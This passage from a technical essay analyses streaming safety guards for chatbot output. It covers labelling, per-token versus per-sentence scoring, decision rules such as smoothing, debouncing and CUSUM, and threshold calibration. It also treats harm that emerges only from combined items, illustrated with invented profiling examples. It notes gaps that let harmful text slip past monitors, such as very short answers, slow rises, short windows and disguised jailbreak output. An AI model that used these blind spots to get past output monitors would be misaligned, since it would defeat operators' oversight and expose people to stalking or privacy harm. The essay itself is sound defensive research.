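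The weakness of this method is that the probe's labels are based on its own scores. If its score rises at "address" because addresses often follow, the next training targets also rise there. Safe answers with the same opening push the score back down, but no person or separate model checks where the harm begins. F1 doesn't measure whether the refined labels are in the right place, because a flag anywhere in a harmful answer counts as correct.

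### Stopping text that is still harmless

The argument for early prevention is that users may read harmful text before the guard reacts. *Predict, Don't React* describes this as an exposure window and argues that a guard should act on likely harm instead of waiting for harm to become explicit. If nearly every continuation of an opening is harmful, stopping there rarely deprives the user of an acceptable answer.

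The counterargument is that the guard can stop a reply because of text the chatbot hasn't written. If the target at "Her home address is" is 0.75, a guard with a threshold of 0.7 would stop both replies about Maria Lopez, including the one that protects her privacy. This mistake is most likely with a well-trained chatbot, which might decline to give the address far more often than the models that supplied the continuations.

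How much the guard gains by acting early depends on what the user would see before the next check. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer turns harmful, $F$ the cost of cutting off a safe answer, and $L$ the harm done by any unsafe text that reaches the user before that check. If the guard will recognise the harm by then, stopping now is better only when

$$pL > (1-p)F.$$

With $p = 0.75$, stopping at "is" makes sense only if $L$ is more than a third of $F$. A service that checks every token before showing it can wait for the next token, "14" or "not", without the user seeing anything harmful. $L$ is then zero, so there is no reason to stop at "is". For a service that shows text immediately and checks it every 200 tokens, $L$ could include the whole address and much else, so a forecast is far more useful.

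This calculation overstates the value of waiting if the guard might miss the harm when it appears. For example, a jailbreak can make the chatbot disguise harmful content, and the prompt and opening may then be the clearest warning.

A forecast can also be a reason to let text through. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer about preventing overdoses, which a guard might stop at the word "overdose". Their system, FreoStream, from June 2026, starts with a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When this guard flags a token, a second model summarises what will probably come next, reasons about the text and summary together, and produces its own verdict. FreoStream stops the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe, so the forecast can only prevent stops.

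Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream on GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but harmless prompts. It wrongly blocked 7.2% of them, compared with 28.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, on which it is built. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded also fell from 17.2% to 12.5%, because the first guard had been trained further. Without the second model, FreoStream wrongly blocked 28.7% of harmless answers and let through 12.0% of jailbreaks. The second model therefore prevented most of the wrongful blocks and let through only half a percentage point more jailbreaks.

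It's less clear that the forecast caused the drop in wrongful blocks. Any second model that can only cancel stops will reduce them, and Wang and colleagues didn't test one that reasons about the text without predicting what follows. They also trained the second model only on predictions that matched how each answer continued. This probably removed many of the openings that could lead to either a harmful or a harmless answer, where forecasting is hardest.

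Onset labels seem the better default for a service that can hold back a little text, because the guard can wait for the harm to appear and still stop it in time. In practice, the two kinds of guard differ only in degree. When Fang and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream, which uses onset labels, even it tended to stop before the first token that people had marked unsafe.

### When harm has no single starting point

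Onset labels mark a single point from which an answer counts as unsafe through to its end. They work well for a leaked address, but less well when an answer gives a woman's first name, then her school, her street and the colour of her front door. Each detail makes her easier to find, and two careful readers could disagree about which one marks the onset.

Datasets tend to leave out answers whose labels are disputed. In HaloGuard's first phase, when two judges disagreed about an answer, Lenin and colleagues marked it as contested and excluded it from the loss, so HaloGuard learned nothing from it. The Qwen Team also dropped test answers on which its annotators disagreed. These choices keep the labels clean but make onset detection look easier than it is.

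Onset labels solve the shared-opening problem only when the harm doesn't depend on what comes later. Suppose two answers both report a rumour that the mayor took bribes, but one then denies it and the other adds invented details. The first answer is safe as a whole, so all its tokens get safe labels, including those in the accusation. In the second, the onset may fall within the accusation, so some of the same words get unsafe labels. Training on both answers then pushes the score for those words towards the middle, just as full-answer labels do for a harmless opening.

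ADTGuard's targets can't represent a denial either, because they never decrease as an answer goes on. Wei and colleagues also add a small penalty to the loss whenever the score falls, though this made almost no difference to F1. StreamGuard's forecast can rise at the accusation and fall again once a denial becomes likely, but the fall doesn't help if the guard has already stopped the answer.

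## Turning many scores into one decision

A token-level guard produces 600 scores over a 600-token answer, but the service needs one decision. The rule for turning the scores into that decision matters as much as the choice of unit, because a stop is final. If the rule is to stop at the first high score, a single high score is enough to cut off a safe answer, even if the other 599 would be low.

### How false alarms add up

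Suppose each check of a safe answer has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

A token-level guard checks a 600-token answer 600 times, which gives 5.8%. If the answer has 60 short sentences, a sentence-level guard checks it 60 times, which gives 0.6%.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates the false-alarm rate allowed per token from the rate allowed per answer. An answer of about 120 tokens has about 120 chances to set off a false alarm, so a detector that may flag only 1% of clean answers needs a rate near 0.01% per token. Itkin studies hallucinations (claims that a model makes up), but the arithmetic is the same for harmful text.

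The real gap between the two guards is smaller, because neighbouring prefixes get similar scores. In the extreme case, a guard would flag either every token of a safe answer or none, so its false-positive rate per answer would equal its rate per token, 0.01%.

Now suppose that every false alarm lasts exactly ten tokens. If the guard wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens, an alarm begins at only 0.001% of them, so about 0.6% of 600-token answers contain one. A guard that checked every tenth token would hit each of those alarms once, so it would also stop about 0.6% of safe answers. Checking every token therefore adds only false alarms that are short enough to fall between the sentence-level guard's checks.

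Many false alarms are not brief. Lenin and colleagues found that an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the answer. If every token were equally likely to trigger one, only 2% would come that early in a 150-token answer. At the first token, the score was 0.59 for safe answers the guard wrongly flagged and 0.24 for other safe answers. The answer has barely begun at that point, so the difference must come from the prompt. A sentence-level guard that misjudged the prompt the same way would stop these answers too.

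### Setting the threshold on whole answers

An operator who measures false alarms per answer doesn't have to guess how closely the scores are related. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm when any of a safe answer's scores crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, the operator runs the guard on a collection of safe answers and records each answer's highest score.

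*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) uses an exact version of this method. With $n$ safe examples and a target false positive rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the highest score of the example in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the examples are in order from lowest to highest. For 999 safe answers and a target of 1%, that is the 990th, so nine of the 999 exceed the threshold. The chance that a new safe answer ever exceeds it is then at most 1%, however strongly its scores depend on each other.

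This guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the examples. A threshold set on cookery questions may produce far more false alarms on medical ones. The 1% is also an average over all the sets of examples the operator might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method that keeps the rate below the target for all but a small, chosen share of those sets. This method usually needs more examples, and its more cautious threshold catches fewer unsafe answers.

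Sharma and colleagues also set their thresholds by the effect on whole conversations, looking for those that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate.

A threshold that suits one purpose may not suit another. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that ResponseGuard, at a threshold chosen for stopping early, withholds 87.7% of harmful text, with a median stop 7% of the way into the answer. A service with a strict limit on false positives would need a higher threshold and would catch less harmful text.

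Research results can also overstate how well a guard would perform in a live service. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points, which is as large as many of the differences between competing guards.

### The published rules

The rules in the next table turn scores into a decision to stop the output. The score at token $t$ is $s_t$, between 0 and 1, and its logit is $z_t$. The thresholds $\eta$ and $c$ differ between guards.

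| Rule | The guard stops the answer at token $t$ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score so far | $\max(s_1, \dots, s_t) \ge \eta$ | Constitutional Classifiers |
| Count | at least $k$ of $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are $\ge \eta$ | Streaming Content Monitor |
| Two in a row | tokens $t-1$ and $t$ are both flagged | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
| Sliding mean | $(z_t + z_{t-1} + \dots + z_{t-15})/16 \ge c$ | Constitutional Classifiers++, in training |
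| Exponential moving average | $e_t \ge c$, where $e_t = (1-a)e_{t-1} + a z_t$ | Constitutional Classifiers++, in use |
| Two-part rule | $s_t \ge 0.975$, or $s_{t-1}$ and $s_t$ are both $\ge 0.70$ | HaloGuard 2.0 |

The simplest rule, and a common one, is to stop at the first score that reaches the threshold, which is the same as taking the highest score so far. Fang and colleagues use this rule in NExT-Guard, and Wang and colleagues define streaming guards in general as those that stop at the first token judged unsafe.

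Li and colleagues call their count "Delay-$k$". The $k$ harmful tokens don't have to be consecutive. With $k = 1$, this is the same as the highest-score rule.

Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token and accepts a flag only if the token before it was also labelled unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this rule "debouncing", after the technique that stops an electrical switch from registering one press as several. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of tokens at random, 87% of safe 200-token answers would contain at least one flagged token, but only about 2% would contain two in a row. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring tokens get similar scores. If half of all false alarms last at least two tokens, debouncing removes only the other half.

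Waiting for confirmation also delays the decision less when the unit is small. A token-level guard needs only one more token, whereas a sentence-level guard needs another sentence, which might contain the whole address. SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, stops at a single flag.

Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores instead. In use, they replace the 16-token average from training with an exponential moving average, which adds a fraction $a$ of the newest logit to a slightly reduced old average, so the system stores one number instead of 16. An isolated spike has little effect on a smoothed score. For example, if one token scores 0.98 and the other fifteen score 0.05, the 16-token mean logit is equivalent to a score of about 0.075.

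Smoothing also delays a correct stop. Suppose the scores jump from 0.05 to 0.95 when an answer turns harmful, and the guard stops the answer once the smoothed score reaches 0.5. The 16-token mean reaches 0.5 after eight tokens. An exponential moving average with $a = 0.12$, which has roughly the same memory, takes six. Six tokens is about four or five English words, which is enough to give a street address.

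Other probes use shorter windows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one that computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists a simpler version that takes the highest window mean. It also lists the mean over the whole text, which a long harmless passage would pull down. For a finished answer, comparing the highest window mean with the threshold gives the same verdict as stopping at the first window whose mean reaches it.

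HaloGuard's rule combines a high threshold for a single token with a lower one for two tokens in a row. Lenin and colleagues intend the high threshold to catch very short harmful answers and the lower one to catch gradual drift. These settings are specific to one trained model. Before its second phase of training, the same guard used a threshold of 0.91 for a single token and 0.86 for three in a row.

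All these rules need at least one score to rise, so they can't detect harm that comes only from combining items if the guard scores each item separately as harmless.

### Four rules on three answers

The rules can lead to different decisions from the same scores, as three example answers show. Answer A is a safe reply about stage lighting. Every token scores 0.05 except "kill" in "kill the lights", which scores 0.98. Lenin and colleagues list this phrase among the harmless ones that can trigger a guard. Answer B is "Mill Lane", in reply to a question about where a private person lives. If each word is one token, the scores are 0.96 and 0.97. Answer C gradually reveals who an anonymous person is, and its six tokens score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

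| Rule | A: safe, one spike | B: harmful, two tokens | C: harmful, slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score at least 0.9 | Wrongly stopped | Caught at token 1 | Missed |
| Three tokens of at least 0.5 | Allowed | Missed | Caught at token 5 |
| Four-token mean of at least 0.6 | Allowed | Missed | Caught at token 6 |
| Two-part rule | Wrongly stopped | Caught at token 2 | Caught at token 6 |

No rule gets all three right. (The four-token mean here is an average of scores, not logits.)

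Changing the threshold can't fix the highest-score rule. The safe answer, A, reaches 0.98 and the slow harmful one, C, reaches only 0.8, so any threshold low enough to catch C also stops A. The rule doesn't account for how long a score stays high, which is the main difference between these two answers.

The count and the mean fail on B because it has only two tokens, so it can't contain three high scores or fill a four-token window. An operator could fix the mean by adding a final check that averages whatever token scores there are when the model stops writing, which would give B a score of 0.965. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar in training, where they average all the available tokens if a text has fewer than 16. The fix works only if the service holds back the last few tokens until the final check. Otherwise, the user will already have read the street name.

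The two-part rule stops A because 0.98 is above its single-token threshold. Requiring two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 would, on its own, get all three answers right, but it could never catch a harmful one-token answer, such as "Yes" in reply to "Does Maria Lopez live at 14 Mill Lane?" Lenin and colleagues accept some false alarms like A to cover such cases. Requiring two high scores in a row also wouldn't always let A through, since a guard's score might stay high at "the" and fall only at "lights".

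### What short answers do to the average

Lenin and colleagues warn that rules based on long runs or window averages can score well on benchmarks and still be unable to flag a short harmful answer. Missing these answers barely changes average F1 because few benchmark answers are that short. Suppose a guard has precision and recall of 85%, and 1% of the harmful answers are only one or two tokens long. If the old rule caught all of these and a new rule misses them all, recall falls to 84% and F1 falls by only about half a point. Removing a few false positives could make up for that.

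They therefore considered only rules that could flag harmful answers of one to three tokens when they built the English version of HaloGuard 2.0. They made an exception for the multilingual version, which flags an answer only when three tokens in a row score 0.675 or above, so it can't flag a harmful "Yes" in any of its 17 languages. It still has the highest F1 score in their multilingual comparison, 83.1. Reporting results separately for very short answers would reveal the problem.

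### Does smoothing or counting help?

As Li and colleagues increased $k$, the precision of the Streaming Content Monitor rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while its recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given the mix of safe and harmful answers in FineHarm, these figures imply that false positives fell from about 15% of safe answers to 1.5%, while the share of harmful answers missed rose from 1% to 9%. For their main results, they used separate validation data to choose the best $k$ between 1 and 10.

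Raising the threshold for each token would also reduce false positives but cause more misses, and these results don't show which method gives the better trade-off. The count never resets, so false positives become more likely as answers get longer. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of tokens at random and $k$ is 5, it stops about 5% of safe 200-token answers but 97% of safe 1,000-token answers. The safe answers in FineHarm average only about 216 words, so the dataset is a poor test of this problem.

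The best direct evidence for smoothing comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that it reduced successful attacks with or without softmax weighting of the loss. Results improved as the smoothing window grew from a single token to about 16, then got worse, presumably because a very long window averages away short harmful passages along with the spikes.

Smoothing also changed how the probe learned, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. A probe trained to keep its average high over 16 tokens may produce steadier scores whatever rule the service applies afterwards. The test also didn't penalise the extra delay, since a late flag counted as much as an early one.

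Studies of more elaborate rules suggest that the quality of the scores matters more. Itkin examines CUSUM, a standard method in factory quality control, which keeps a running total of the evidence:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - r).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Logits above the reference value $r$ increase $S_t$ and lower ones reduce it, but never below zero. A long harmless opening therefore can't offset later harm, and the effect of one moderate spike soon fades.

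Itkin compared how quickly detectors reacted to the hallucinations they caught, with every detector set to the same false alarm rate. A linear classifier took 31 tokens and a more flexible one took 18, though both scored each token separately. A network that accumulated evidence from token to token took 11 to 13. Itkin attributes only about a quarter of the improvement to accumulation, so most of it came from better scores.

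The false alarm rate in this comparison was one per 100 clean tokens, which would be far too high for a service that cuts off answers. Even at that rate, every detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations at their onset. Harmful text may be easier to recognise than a false claim, but the reaction times above exclude all missed cases.

Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold with a method that learns which scores are typical at each step and tests whether the evidence against an answer has become strong enough. On FineHarm, using scores from the Streaming Content Monitor, the single threshold caught more harmful answers and caught them earlier. On a set of conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave, using scores from Llama Guard, the more complex method caught the most, but the single threshold was again quicker. Every method caught fewer than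 80% of the harmful conversations. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* reports that on streamed video, too, a rule with no memory did better than rules that accumulate evidence.

These findings are compatible with the benefit Cunningham and colleagues saw. Their probe is linear and reads the chatbot's activations directly, so its scores may jump around more than those of a language model trained as a guard, which would give smoothing more noise to remove. An operator can check whether smoothing helps by setting each rule to the same false positive rate on whole answers and comparing what each one catches, including very short answers and scores that rise slowly. It makes sense to start with the highest-score rule and add smoothing or confirmation only if it does better in that test.

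### Flags that start a second check

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe uses the kind of second check that *PGuard* supports. A probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The system ran in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its verdicts did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so about 110 exchanges went through the second check for each one the system would have refused. Ending an answer every time the probe flagged it would have made the system unusable.

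The highest-score rule suits the first stage of such a system, because a spike like the one in answer A wastes only some computing time if the second classifier labels the phrase harmless. The first stage can also use a lower threshold. At 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would pass on answer C, whose score rises slowly, at the fifth token. The first stage must miss few harmful answers, because the second classifier checks only what the probe passes on.

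## Lists whose items are harmless one by one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Maria Lopez, the teacher, and the reply lists six facts:

1. She teaches at the primary school on Church Road.
2. She swims at the leisure centre on Tuesday evenings.
3. She drives an old green hatchback.
4. She walks her dog on the river path before work.
5. She usually parks on the far side of the leisure centre.
6. Her partner works abroad until June.

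A village newsletter could print any one of these items, but from all of them together a stranger could learn where and when to find her alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, warns that models can turn harmless public data into tools for surveillance or stalking.

This is harm by combination: a set of items is harmful although no item in it is harmful alone. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, define it formally for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and the definition carries over to lists. Take a prompt $x$ and items $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let "harm" be the verdict of a careful reader. Then

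$$\text{harm}(x) = \text{false}, \qquad \text{harm}(a_i) = \text{false for every } i, \qquad \text{harm}(x, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \text{true}.$$

The condition on the prompt excludes requests like "Help me follow Maria Lopez home", which a guard could block without reading the answer.

A list with one harmful item is an easier problem. FineHarm includes a reply to a request to sort some numbers, write a poem, give a breakfast recipe and help break into an email account. Only the part about the email account is harmful, and a guard that scores each sentence separately could find it.

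### Three ways for items to combine

In the list about Maria Lopez, the choice of facts is itself informative. Public documents may contain a hundred facts about her, most of them useless to a stalker, and the list consists of six useful ones. A friendly profile might include two or three of the same facts alongside her degree subject and favourite hymn.

Details that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. Suppose an answer describes an anonymous blogger who lives in a town of 20,000 adults. If one adult in 100 is a nurse, saying that the blogger is a nurse leaves 200 candidates. Adding that the blogger has twins leaves four, if one adult in 50 does. Adding that the blogger sings in the choir leaves one, if one adult in four does. This assumes that the three details are unrelated. No single detail identifies the blogger, and any of the three could be the last one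 needed, depending on their order.

Whether a list is harmful can also depend on the prompt. "Anna, Priya and Joan" is a harmless reply to "Who is on the early shift?" but discloses private information in reply to "Which of my colleagues are pregnant?" A guard that reads only the answer can't tell these cases apart, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues moved to one that reads the prompt and answer together.

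### Why separate scores fail

Suppose a guard scores each item in a list without reading the others and flags the list if the highest score reaches the threshold $\eta$. Suppose, too, that each item in a harmful list $H$ also appears in some safe list, as Maria's six facts might.

To let a safe list through, the guard must score all its items below $\eta$. If it lets every safe list through, it must score every item that occurs in any of them below $\eta$. That includes all the items in $H$, so $H$ gets through as well:

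$$\max_{a \in S} s(a) < \eta \;\text{ for every safe list } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{a \in H} s(a) < \eta.$$

Even with a larger model or more training data, the guard can catch $H$ only by flagging at least one safe list. For example, it might give a high score to "swims at the leisure centre on Tuesday evenings" and then block the swimming club's page about its members. This matters less if the item hardly ever occurs in safe lists, and an operator may then accept the occasional false positive.

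Adding up the scores works better in the blogger's case. Each detail's score is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks the pool of candidates. "Nurse" scores 6.6, "has twins" 5.6 and "sings in the choir" 2.0. Before rounding, the scores add up to about 14.3, the logarithm of the original 20,000 candidates, so a threshold at that total stops the answer when one candidate remains. The sum is meaningful only if all the details describe the same person. If the twins belong to the blogger's neighbour, the total is the same but the answer identifies nobody.

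Adding up item scores also fails completely in another case. Two names are harmless together, as in a staff list, and so are two diagnoses, as in a health leaflet, but a name with that person's diagnosis discloses private medical information. The next table gives each name a score of 0.4 and each diagnosis 0.6, with a threshold of 1.

| List | Sum of scores | Harmful? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
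| Anna Reid, Tom Hale | 0.8 | No | No |
| Epilepsy, diabetes | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Anna Reid, epilepsy | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Hale, diabetes | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

No other choice of scores gets all four right. Call the scores of the names $a$ and $b$ and those of the diagnoses $c$ and $d$. To let the two safe lists through, the guard needs

$$a + b < \eta \quad\text{and}\quad c + d < \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a + b + c + d < 2\eta.$$

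To catch the two disclosures, it needs

$$a + c \ge \eta \quad\text{and}\quad b + d \ge \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a + b + c + d \ge 2\eta.$$

The total can't be both below $2\eta$ and at least $2\eta$.

Averaging also fails because all four lists have two items, so it only halves each sum. The formula $1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$, which treats the scores as independent chances of harm, fails because applying a threshold to it is equivalent to applying a corresponding threshold to the sum of the values $-\log(1-s_i)$. CUSUM, the running total that never falls below zero, can't separate the four lists as written here either.

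A rule based on pairs can solve the example, for instance by multiplying the number of names by the number of diagnoses and flagging any list where the result is at least 1. But it would also flag "Anna Reid will hand out the epilepsy leaflets", so the guard has to determine whose diagnosis it is. Zhou and colleagues call the link between a fact and a person the binding.

### Beaches and traffic jams

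Machine-learning researchers ran into the same limit long before chatbots. In multiple-instance learning, the training data consists of sets of items with one label for each set, much as a response-level label covers all the tokens of an answer. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) describes the field's standard assumption that a positive set contains at least one positive item and a negative set contains none. If this is true, taking the highest score makes sense, because one positive item is enough to make the whole set positive.

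Their survey also gives examples where it is false. In one, a photograph is cut into segments. Sand also appears in pictures of deserts and water in pictures of the sea, but a picture of a beach needs both, so a method that looks for a single "beach" segment fails. Another example is a traffic jam, which requires many cars, though each car looks the same as it would on an open road.

*Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes two alternative assumptions that fit these examples. Under a presence-based assumption, a set is positive if each of several required concepts occurs in it at least once, as with sand and water, or a name and a diagnosis. Under a threshold-based assumption, each concept must occur at least a certain number of times, as with cars, or details about the blogger. Neither requires the name to be bound to the diagnosis, so if "name" and "diagnosis"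 were the required concepts, both would wrongly flag Anna Reid and her leaflets.

Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that methods that represent the whole set do better when combinations of items determine the label. They also cite a finding that methods built for combinations did well on data that fit the standard assumption. This suggests that a guard could learn to detect harmful combinations without getting worse at detecting ordinary harm, although the comparisons used older methods and data such as images and molecules.

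Li and colleagues build the standard assumption into the Streaming Content Monitor's training by penalising it when it judges an answer harmful but none of the answer's tokens harmful. This assumption is a problem for harm by combination only when each item is labelled in isolation. If an item's label can depend on the items before it, "epilepsy" can be harmful after "Anna Reid" and harmless in a leaflet, so the disclosure does contain a harmful item.

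### Secrets made of unclassified facts

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by ISOO, the office that oversees government secrecy, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal an association or relationship that the individual facts do not. That association or relationship must itself meet the standards for classification.

The US rules for nuclear information, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), go further by distinguishing two cases. "Association" means that different facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement, just as a name and a diagnosis together produce a disclosure. "Compilation" means that a large number of often similar pieces gain value through their selection, arrangement or completeness. Maria's six facts fit the description of compilation, except that six is not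 a large number.

The difference between association and compilation affects how officials label a document. They can mark individual portions as secret, which is much like labelling the sentences of an answer. If the secret is an association and they mark portions, they must mark every portion that belongs to it. If the document is secret by compilation, they never mark portions and label only the whole. A guard that followed the compilation rule would keep a label for the whole response without singling out one of the six facts as harmful.

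Quist (1991), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that harmless parts can't make a secret. He compared a secret to a photograph cut up like a puzzle. If the whole picture is secret, officials must classify at least one key piece, or an adversary could collect all the pieces and put them together. He also argued that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does zero damage in total.

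The argument about zeros holds only if damage is additive, and the names and diagnoses show that it needn't be. But Quist's claim is narrower than it sounds, because he treats association as a separate matter and accepts that it can make information secret. He also excludes collections to which the compiler has added something substantive, such as an expert's choice of what to include. He has a good point about the remaining collections, which only bring existing facts together, since a foreign intelligence service can do its own collecting. But a stalker has fewer resources, and several evenings of searching may be a deterrent that a chatbot removes.

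Quist recommends classifying some of the pieces. A guard that did this would treat a fact such as the swimming as harmful wherever it occurs, which would cause false positives. Quist also quotes a more flexible rule from a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, for shipping and production records that reveal little individually but a lot together. Officials were to give enough of the records a higher classification that nobody could assemble a revealing number of them at the lower level. A streaming guard could similarly let the first few facts through and stop the list before it becomes revealing.

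### How a dataset can lose these answers

A guard can learn about harm by combination only if its training data contains examples of it. FineHarm may contain very few, because Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if their language model had labelled at least one of its sentences harmful. This filter cut the number of harmful answers by about 9%, from 14,064 to 12,837.

The filter has a practical purpose, since there is no clear way to choose which words to label harmful in an answer without a harmful sentence. But a list that is harmful only as a whole may have no harmful sentence.

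Li and colleagues describe no other filter between the two totals, so this one probably accounts for the whole 9% drop in harmful answers. But labelling errors could explain much of the drop, so 9% is not a reliable estimate of the share of harmful answers that are harmful by combination. The same step removed 45% of the benign answers, from 29,564 to 16,245, because the model had labelled at least one of their sentences harmful. The model was instructed to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones, which would produce many such labels.

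A model that marks sentences so freely should rarely leave a truly harmful answer unmarked, so some of the 1,227 were probably harmless answers with the wrong response-level label. Others may have been harmful only in light of the prompt. Under the published instructions, the model receives only the answer, so it would have had no reason to mark "Anna, Priya and Joan". The filter therefore removed at most 1,227 cases of harm by combination.

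More of these lists could have been lost at an earlier stage. An uncensored language model wrote 5,726 of the original harmful answers, and three automated moderation services voted on whether each answer it generated was harmful. If two of the three voted that a list was harmless, it was never counted as harmful.

The test set comes from the same filtered collection, so the Streaming Content Monitor's high scores on FineHarm are almost no evidence of how well it handles lists like Maria's. The team could have kept the 1,227 answers for the part of training that uses only response-level labels, preferably after checking those labels by hand.

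### What each unit can catch

Whether a guard can catch these lists depends mainly on what text it reads at each check, and much less on how often it checks. In the next table, "yes" means the guard has enough information to recognise the example, though it may still miss it.

| Text the guard reads | Maria's six facts | Anna Reid's diagnosis | Pregnant colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | No | No | No |
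| A window of three items | In part | If it is close to her name | No |
| The answer so far | Yes, after enough facts | Yes, at the second item | No |
| The answer so far and the prompt | Yes, after enough facts | Yes, at the second item | Yes, at the first name |
| The complete answer and the prompt | Yes, at the end | Yes, at the end | Yes, at the end |

Both proofs apply to a guard that scores single sentences or words in isolation. Neither applies to SentGuard or to most real token-level guards, because these score the whole answer so far. The fact that harmless items can be harmful together is therefore a good reason not to judge fragments in isolation, but it is not a reason to prefer sentences to tokens.

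Commercial guards that read fixed windows can lose the connection, because overlap helps only if the name and the diagnosis are close together.

Zhou and colleagues tested AI agents on office tasks in which a fact about a person on one page made something on another page dangerous. The team asked some of the agents, just before they confirmed the final step, whether the action should go ahead. When the fact was in a record on the site where they were working, the agents said no in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks. When it was in an email they had read several screens earlier, they said no in only 2% to 14%. The agents could look back at just two earlier screenshots, so the email had probably dropped out of view, much as an early list item does when a classifier's window is short.

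Having all the text isn't enough, though. In another test, Zhou and colleagues gave models all the relevant pages at once and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that could reason before answering chose "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the safe ones. Without reasoning, they chose it for 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of the safe ones. The models had the same facts in both conditions, so most of the difference came from how well they put those facts together.

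This is a disadvantage for fast guards, because a probe that scores a token in under a millisecond has no time to reason in writing about what six facts reveal together. It may learn to recognise familiar combinations, such as a name next to a diagnosis, but unusual ones seem to need a slower guard that reasons. That guard could run on the complete answer or whenever a fast one finds several personal details about the same private individual.

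### At which item to stop

Even if a guard detects the pattern, its designers still have to decide when it should act. Suppose 100 answers begin with the same fact about Maria Lopez. Ten of them give the full profile and the other 90 are harmless. As the profile gets longer, fewer of the harmless answers match it. The figures in the table are invented and assume that the service holds back each fact until the guard has checked it.

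| Guard stops at | Safe answers stopped | Profiles stopped | Facts already shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Fact 2 | 60 | 10 | 1 |
| Fact 3 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Fact 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Fact 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Fact 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Waiting for more items before blocking a list avoids cutting off safe answers, but it gives the stalker more information. This choice is harder than the one at "Her home address is", where a service that checks text before showing it loses nothing by waiting, because each list item the classifier waits for is part of the harm.

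The best place to stop depends on how useful an incomplete list is. Anna Reid's name is useless without the diagnosis, so the guard should wait for the second item and withhold it. Stopping the list about the blogger at the third detail leaves four candidates, which may be too few to keep the blogger anonymous. Five of the six facts about Maria are nearly as useful as all six, so an operator might reasonably stop that list at the fourth or fifth, even though this will cut off a few harmless profiles.

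The order of the items also matters. If the chatbot mentions the choir first and the nursing last, the guard should stop at the nursing. An onset label therefore marks a place in one answer, and the same detail will be safe in one training example and unsafe in another. Only a guard that reads the earlier items can learn from these labels. Even then, a guard that classifies whole lists well may still stop at the wrong item. Carbonneau and colleagues note that the best method for classifying sets is rarely the best for classifying their items.

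Benchmarks can deny credit to guards that stop too soon. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which covers requests that become harmful only in context, notes that a simple test would give credit for a flag on any part of a harmful series, including parts that the AI system goes on to refuse. It instead counts only flags that fall within a "harm window", which has an earliest and a latest acceptable point. For the example in the table, a window from the fourth fact to the fifth would give no credit to a guard that stopped everything at the first mention of Maria's school.

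### Tests on screens, agents and conversations

No public benchmark appears to isolate harm that arises only when items are combined in a list that a chatbot streams as text. The closest is SEAM, which has 600 tasks for agents that use a computer. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session's page lists the water temperature as 40 °C, and her client record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task has a safe version that differs in one fact; in this case, the water is 32 °C.

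Zhou and colleagues also checked that the harm depends on the combination. They showed a model either single pages or the full set from both versions of each task, and asked whether it was safe to proceed. Its answers separated the harmful version from the safe one almost perfectly when it had the full set, but on average not at all when it had only the page about the person or only the page about the session.

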